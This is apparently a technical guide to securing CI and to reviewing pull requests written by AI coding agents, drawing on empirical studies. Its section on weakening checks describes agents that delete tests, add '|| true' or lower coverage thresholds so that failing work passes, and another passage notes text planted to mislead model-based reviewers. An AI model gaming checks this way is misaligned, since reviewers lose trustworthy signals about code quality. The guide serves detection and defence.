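Some generated files have to be committed. A lockfile keeps a project's dependency versions fixed only if it is in the repository. As of March 2025, 81.4% of the 4,859 projects that Gamage and colleagues examined had committed one. Most of the interviewed developers who didn't commit a lockfile maintained libraries, whose users wouldn't receive the lockfile anyway. Snapshots have to be committed because tests compare new output with them. Compiled workflows do too, because GitHub can run them only if they are in the repository.

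It is usually better to build API clients and bundles in CI than to commit them. But then nobody can review the exact output before the merge, and a compromised generator can change the product without changing the repository. The project should therefore pin the generator and run the build with as few permissions as possible. It should also store a hash of the output with each release, so that someone can later rebuild the release and compare hashes.

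If the shop keeps its API client in the repository, for example because developers want to read it without running the generator, a job can repeat the comparison on every pull request:

```yaml
- run: npm ci --ignore-scripts
- run: rm -rf src/generated && npm run generate
- run: git diff --exit-code && test -z "$(git status --porcelain)"
```

The job needs only the `contents: read` permission. When it fails, the log shows the lines that differ, so the author can see whether the cause is a hand edit, forgetting to run the generator or using the wrong version of it.

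## What automated checks and human reviewers catch

The job that regenerates the shop's API client finds hand edits in nine files. The other changes in the invoice pull request need other checks or reviewers, each using different information.

### What each inspector can see

A secret scanner searches text for known key formats and for strings that look random. A dependency check such as `npm audit` looks for packages with published flaws. Static analysis covers pattern scanners such as Semgrep, migration linters, and tools that trace a value from the form where a customer types it to the command that uses it. A model-based reviewer is a language model that reads the diff, sometimes along with other files, and comments on it.

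| Inspector | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner | The payment-service key in a test file | A database password made of ordinary words |
| Dependency check | Version 4.2.0 of the PDF package, which has a published flaw | A malicious release that nobody has reported |
| Static analysis | A customer's file name pasted into a shell command | The invoice route that never checks who owns the invoice |
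| Model-based reviewer | The same route, if the model also sees that similar routes have the check | A rule that nobody wrote down, such as who may cancel an invoice |
| Human reviewer | The dropped `reference` column, which customers still quote when they pay | One altered address in 780 lines of lockfile |

Automated checks miss problems mostly because they lack information, while human reviewers also run out of attention. In Sakib and colleagues' study, bots and human reviewers together missed 81.1% of the genuine credentials. Reviewers also find fewer defects in files near the end of the list, whereas a secret scanner searches every file equally thoroughly. The reviewer can leave the first two rows to tools and spend the time on access rules and data.

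The secret scanner should run before the agent pushes its branch, while removing the key is still enough.

### How people review agents' security changes

Siddiq and colleagues confirmed that 1,293 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset (3.85%) were security-related. Of the 1,130 that had closed, 61.5% were merged, compared with 77.3% of the other agent pull requests. The security-related pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with about 7 minutes for the others, and received an average of 2.5 comments instead of 1.0.

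The researchers conclude that people scrutinise agents' security changes more closely, but the merge rates by agent suggest a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

| Agent | Security-related share of its pull requests | Merge rate, security-related | Merge rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
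| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% |

Codex wrote about two thirds of the agents' pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones, and most of its work merges within minutes. If the other pull requests had the same mix of agents as the security-related ones, about 65% of them would have merged, and the gap in merge rates between the two groups would shrink from 15.8 percentage points to less than 4. The gap was similar for people's pull requests in the same repositories, at 4.3 points (79.2% of security-related pull requests merged, against 83.5% of the others). The data therefore give little support to the researchers' claim that the security penalty is 3.7 times larger for agents.

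Security-related pull requests were merged as often as others when their descriptions had up to 69 words. Among pull requests with longer descriptions, 53.4% of the security-related ones were merged, compared with 60.2% of the others.

Changes to security settings and compliance files, the category closest to the permission changes in this report, had the shortest median time to close, at 52 minutes. The median for new security features was almost ten hours. However, a few settings and compliance changes stayed open so long that their category also had the highest average, at 127 hours.

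Rejected pull requests had slightly longer titles than merged ones (59.8 characters versus 52.7) and changed more lines (an average of 2,720 versus 1,873). A security term in the title made almost no difference. These signals are too weak to use for sorting pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues' most accurate model trained on titles and descriptions predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "merged". Rejection is also a poor measure of danger, since projects close pull requests for many other reasons.

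In a later study, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found only 675 security-related pull requests among the same 33,596. They searched mostly for terms that describe flaws and attacks, such as "injection", "race condition" and "path traversal". This produced 1,047 candidates, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept 675 of them. Siddiq and colleagues also searched for words such as "password", "token" and "auth", which find new login features as well as repairs. They had 2,598 candidates and checked them by hand.

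Removing the new security features and configuration changes from the larger set leaves about 620 pull requests, so the two studies may largely agree on how often agents fix flaws. However, nobody has compared the two lists directly, and Rabbi and colleagues didn't check the 372 candidates that Gemini discarded, so their count may be too low. In the smaller set, 61.8% of closed pull requests were merged, which is close to the merge rate in the larger set.

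Two of the researchers read the discussions of all 219 rejected pull requests and assigned a reason to each.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| Closed after a period of inactivity | 12.3% |
| New bugs or broken interfaces | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| No useful improvement | 5.5% |
| Someone else had already made the change | 5.0% |
| Unclear comments | 5.0% |
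| Failed tests or too few tests | 4.1% |
| Code style | 3.7% |
| Other reasons, including distrust of AI-written code (1.8%) | 9.2% |

No category is specifically for security flaws, though some of these flaws may be counted as new bugs. More than half of the rejections came with no explanation or followed inactivity, so the developer has no feedback from them to pass on to the agent.

Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. It reported at least one new problem in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), most often slow text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to stall a program. Their figures by agent work out to 14.4% of merged pull requests and 13.2% of rejected ones, so the projects' decisions to merge or reject had little to do with what the scanner would have reported. Nobody checked the alerts by hand, so some are probably false.

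### Twice the load per reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests opened per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times.

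| | Start of the comparison | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so the decline in human review wasn't limited to AI-authored pull requests.

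The researchers don't report how long people spent on each review. To see what the figures imply, suppose a reviewer has 10 hours a month for reviewing and there were 20 pull requests per reviewer at the start.

| | Before | After, reviewing everything | After, reviewing 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Number reviewed | 18 (89%) | 40 | 27 |
| Minutes for each | 34 | 15 | 22 |
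| Seconds per line, at the median size | 58 | 15 | 22 |

A reviewer who tries to keep up has about a quarter as much time per line as before. Skipping a third of the pull requests leaves somewhat more time for the rest, but nobody reviews the skipped ones. The real change would be smaller if reviewers worked longer hours or read AI-written code faster, and the study can't rule out either possibility.

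Reading order matters more than a few extra minutes. If the reviewer spreads 15 minutes evenly over all 1,900 lines of the invoice pull request, each line gets about half a second. If the reviewer starts with the 58 lines that need a security reading, each of those can get about 15 seconds.

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that it doesn't capture defects or incidents.

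The revert rate is even less informative about security, because people revert a change only after noticing a problem. A job with `write-all` permissions runs without errors, and customers may never find out that strangers can download their invoices. Developers may also fix a known problem with a new pull request instead of a revert. Suppose one pull request in a thousand widens a permission without anyone noticing. A company that goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 would then merge about three such changes a month instead of one, and its revert rate would stay the same. To find out whether its merged changes had become less secure, the company would have to examine a random sample of them for flaws.

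The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other companies may see smaller effects. Pull requests in open-source projects often get little review too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in 332 active repositories, the human review rate was 3 to 12 percentage points lower (median 8) for AI pull requests. That gap was no longer consistent when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, but reviewers' comments per line of code declined with or without this weighting.

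Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of the five agents they studied received more comments on average than those from people. A few long discussions can raise the average even if most agent pull requests get no comments.

### Model-based reviewers

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 popular review tools that run in GitHub workflows. They collected 22,326 comments from 178 repositories and examined 4,486 of them in detail, along with 1,166 comments by people in the same projects. Two language models judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion and whether the developers then followed it. On a hand-labelled sample, the models were right about 91% of the time.

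| Source of the comment | Comments that led to a change |
|---|---|
| Two tools that comment on a whole file | 0.9% and 4.2% |
| Two tools that comment on particular lines | 6.5% and 19.2% |
| Human reviewers | 60.0% |

For the most widely used tool, 40.4% of comments gave the developer nothing to act on because they were summaries, praise or general advice such as "test thoroughly". These tools mostly used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so the percentages are weak evidence about reviewers in late 2026. The difference between the two kinds of tool may last longer, since a comment attached to a line shows the developer where to look.

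The study measured how developers responded to the comments. This doesn't show whether the comments were correct, because a developer can ignore a correct warning or follow a bad suggestion. A project choosing a reviewer needs to know its detection rate (the share of real flaws it finds) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes it wrongly flags).

Usage figures for current review products don't show what share of flaws they catch or how often they raise false alarms. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports only that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year. The closest figures come from Sakib and colleagues' study, in which two models found 77.5% of the labelled smells and 9.2% of their findings disagreed with the human labels, but it tested the models as research tools, not as a review product.

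That 9.2% would probably be much higher for rare flaws. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pull requests contain a dangerous change, and a reviewer detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The reviewer raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, nearly half the alarms would be real. A project that blocks merges on a model's findings therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, or developers will learn to dismiss the findings.

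A project can measure both rates on its own code. The developer puts 20 previously fixed flaws back, each in a separate branch, and adds 100 harmless changes. If the reviewer finds 15 of the 20 flaws, its detection rate is 75%, but with so few flaws the true rate could be from about 50% to 90%. The team should repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

Attackers can also try to mislead the reviewer with text, such as a comment claiming that the security team has already approved a route. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* cites a 2026 benchmark, Sevra-bench, on this kind of social engineering. A model-based reviewer should therefore have no access to secrets and no permission to merge.

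### A reviewer built on the author's model

The simplest arrangement is for the model that wrote the code to review it in a new session. A new session can help because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and tools. Deng and colleagues' agents sometimes identified a risk but left the flaw in place, and a reviewer instructed to block such changes could have acted on the same information. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a one-sentence security reminder improved results, which also suggests that models often fail to use security information they have learned.

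The main objection is that the reviewer may make the same wrong assumptions as the author, or be misled by the same text. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference.

If an agent omitted the ownership check from 100 routes and a reviewer missed 30% of such omissions, 30 would get through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 9 if their mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same routes, 30 would still get through.

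A reviewing model from another company may still make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. In Churilov's test, models from four companies invented some of the same package names. None of these experiments compared a separate reviewer using the model that wrote the code with one using a different model, so the size of the benefit from switching models is unknown. A project can estimate it by running both reviewers on its 20 old flaws and counting how many both miss.

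A review by the same model that wrote the code takes little effort and is probably better than none, but it shouldn't count as the required approval. It is likely to help more if the reviewer has information the author didn't, such as the table of who may do what with an invoice. The reviewer should also start without the author's conversation, which contains the reasoning that led to the mistake.

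### Changes that weaken the checks

When a check fails, an agent can weaken the check instead of fixing the code. GitHub's guide lists removed tests, skipped style checks and `|| true` among the changes agents make to get a passing result, and it recommends blocking the merge until the author justifies any weakening of CI.

Adding a few characters to a test command can make a failed step pass. An automation service marks a step as passed if its command returns an exit code of zero. In `npm test || true`, the shell runs `true` whenever the tests fail, and `true` always returns zero. The log still shows the failed tests, but the pull request gets a green tick.

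| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Deleting a test or marking it `skip` | The tests that remain still pass |
| Adding `\|\| true` or `continue-on-error: true` | A failed step no longer fails the job |
| Lowering the coverage threshold | New code can merge without tests |
| Adding an `if` condition to a job | The job may never run, and GitHub counts a skipped job as successful |
| Adding `--audit-level=critical` to `npm audit` | Flaws of high severity no longer fail the check |
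| Adding a `nosemgrep` comment | Semgrep ignores the line |

Lowering a check's threshold can look like routine maintenance. Suppose tests run 800 of the shop's 1,000 lines, exactly the 80% the project requires. The agent adds 200 lines without tests, and coverage falls to 67%. It then lowers the requirement to 65%, so every check passes even though no test runs the new code.

A search finds many of these edits:

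```
git diff main...invoice-pdf | grep -nE \
  '^\+.*(\|\| true|continue-on-error|skip|nosemgrep|audit-level)'
git diff --diff-filter=DR --name-status main...invoice-pdf -- tests
```

The first command shows suspicious additions, and the second lists deleted and renamed test files. Neither finds a lower threshold or a test that now expects the wrong answer. To catch those, the reviewer can run the main branch's tests on the new code, in a container without credentials:

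```
git restore --source=main -- tests package.json
npm test
```

Some failures will be legitimate, because the pull request may change behaviour on purpose or need a package that the old manifest doesn't list. Each failure still gives the reviewer something specific to ask the author. The guide also recommends the reverse check, which is to run each new test on the old code and confirm that it fails. If the agent's test for the ownership check passes on code without that check, the test doesn't verify it.

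GitHub's guide proposes a ten-minute review in which reviewers look at CI changes before any application code. They then spend three minutes tracing the most important path through the program, and one minute on security only if the change handles untrusted input or involves a workflow that calls a language model. The review has no separate step for new dependencies, migrations or lockfiles. The guide suggests `permissions: read-all` as a reasonable default for workflows, which is broader than the single scope the shop's test job needs. Its advice to let Copilot review first may be sound, but GitHub sells Copilot.

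### Merge rules and their costs

A reviewer with 15 minutes will sometimes forget a step, so the project should have the repository enforce the most important ones.

**Code owners for risky paths.** A branch rule can refuse to merge until one of the people whom the CODEOWNERS file names for a path approves:

```
/.github/           @shop/security
/db/migrations/     @shop/database
/src/routes/        @shop/backend
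/package.json       @shop/backend
/package-lock.json  @shop/backend
```

GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the branch being merged into, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers. When several patterns match a file, the last one applies, so a general line such as `* @shop/everyone` at the end would override all the others. `CODEOWNERS` belongs in `.github/`, where the first rule protects it.

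Requiring owners' approval makes authors wait and interrupts the owners. About 10% of the merged agent pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied touched infrastructure. At that rate, a team that merges 100 agent pull requests a month would have about 10 to review. If each took 20 minutes, that would be a little over three hours of an owner's time, and routes, migrations and packages would add more. If the list of paths that need approval grows to cover most of the repository, the owners will start approving without reading. Each path also needs at least two owners, or work will stop when one is on holiday.

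If a required job's commands are in the pull request, the agent can make the job pass by changing them. On some plans, GitHub lets an organisation require a workflow from a separate repository. This protects the workflow file, but not any scripts it calls from the pull request. For example, if the workflow runs `npm test`, the pull request's package.json still determines what that command does. The protected workflow should therefore contain its own commands and settings for checks such as searching for secrets, comparing permissions and rejecting lockfile entries that download packages from outside the registry.

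Someone has to maintain these checks, and a false alarm blocks every developer until that person fixes it. A legitimate change to a check also takes a second pull request in another repository. Two or three protected checks are enough for a small shop, and ordinary tests can stay where developers can edit them.

Someone other than the author should approve each pull request. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but if a bot account opens one, the developer who instructed the agent may be able to approve it without anyone else reviewing the work. The approval rule should count that developer as an author. It should also ignore approvals by bots and cancel existing approvals when new commits arrive, because an agent can keep pushing after a reviewer has approved.

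This rule is hard for small teams to follow. A project with one developer can't follow it at all, and would have to pay an outside reviewer for the riskiest changes or at least wait a day before rereading them. In a larger team, the reviewer may approve a change without reading it. In He and colleagues' data, the share of pull requests with only silent approvals stayed at about half, and the rule doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully before approving it silently.

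GitHub's guide advises asking for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence, if the agent gives no plan, or if CI is failing and the diff changes only test files. The invoice work could become four pull requests, one each for the migration, the PDF package with its lockfile, the workflow, and the download page with its route and generated client. The person who knows the database could then review the 14-line migration without having to find it in a 1,900-line diff.

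Splitting the work into four pull requests means four test runs and four approvals, and the parts have to merge in the right order. It can also hide a risk that appears only when the parts are combined. For example, if one pull request removes a login check that no page seems to need and the next adds a page that needs it, each can look harmless on its own. The author should link the pull requests, and one reviewer should run the two-account test on the combined result before the shop deploys it.
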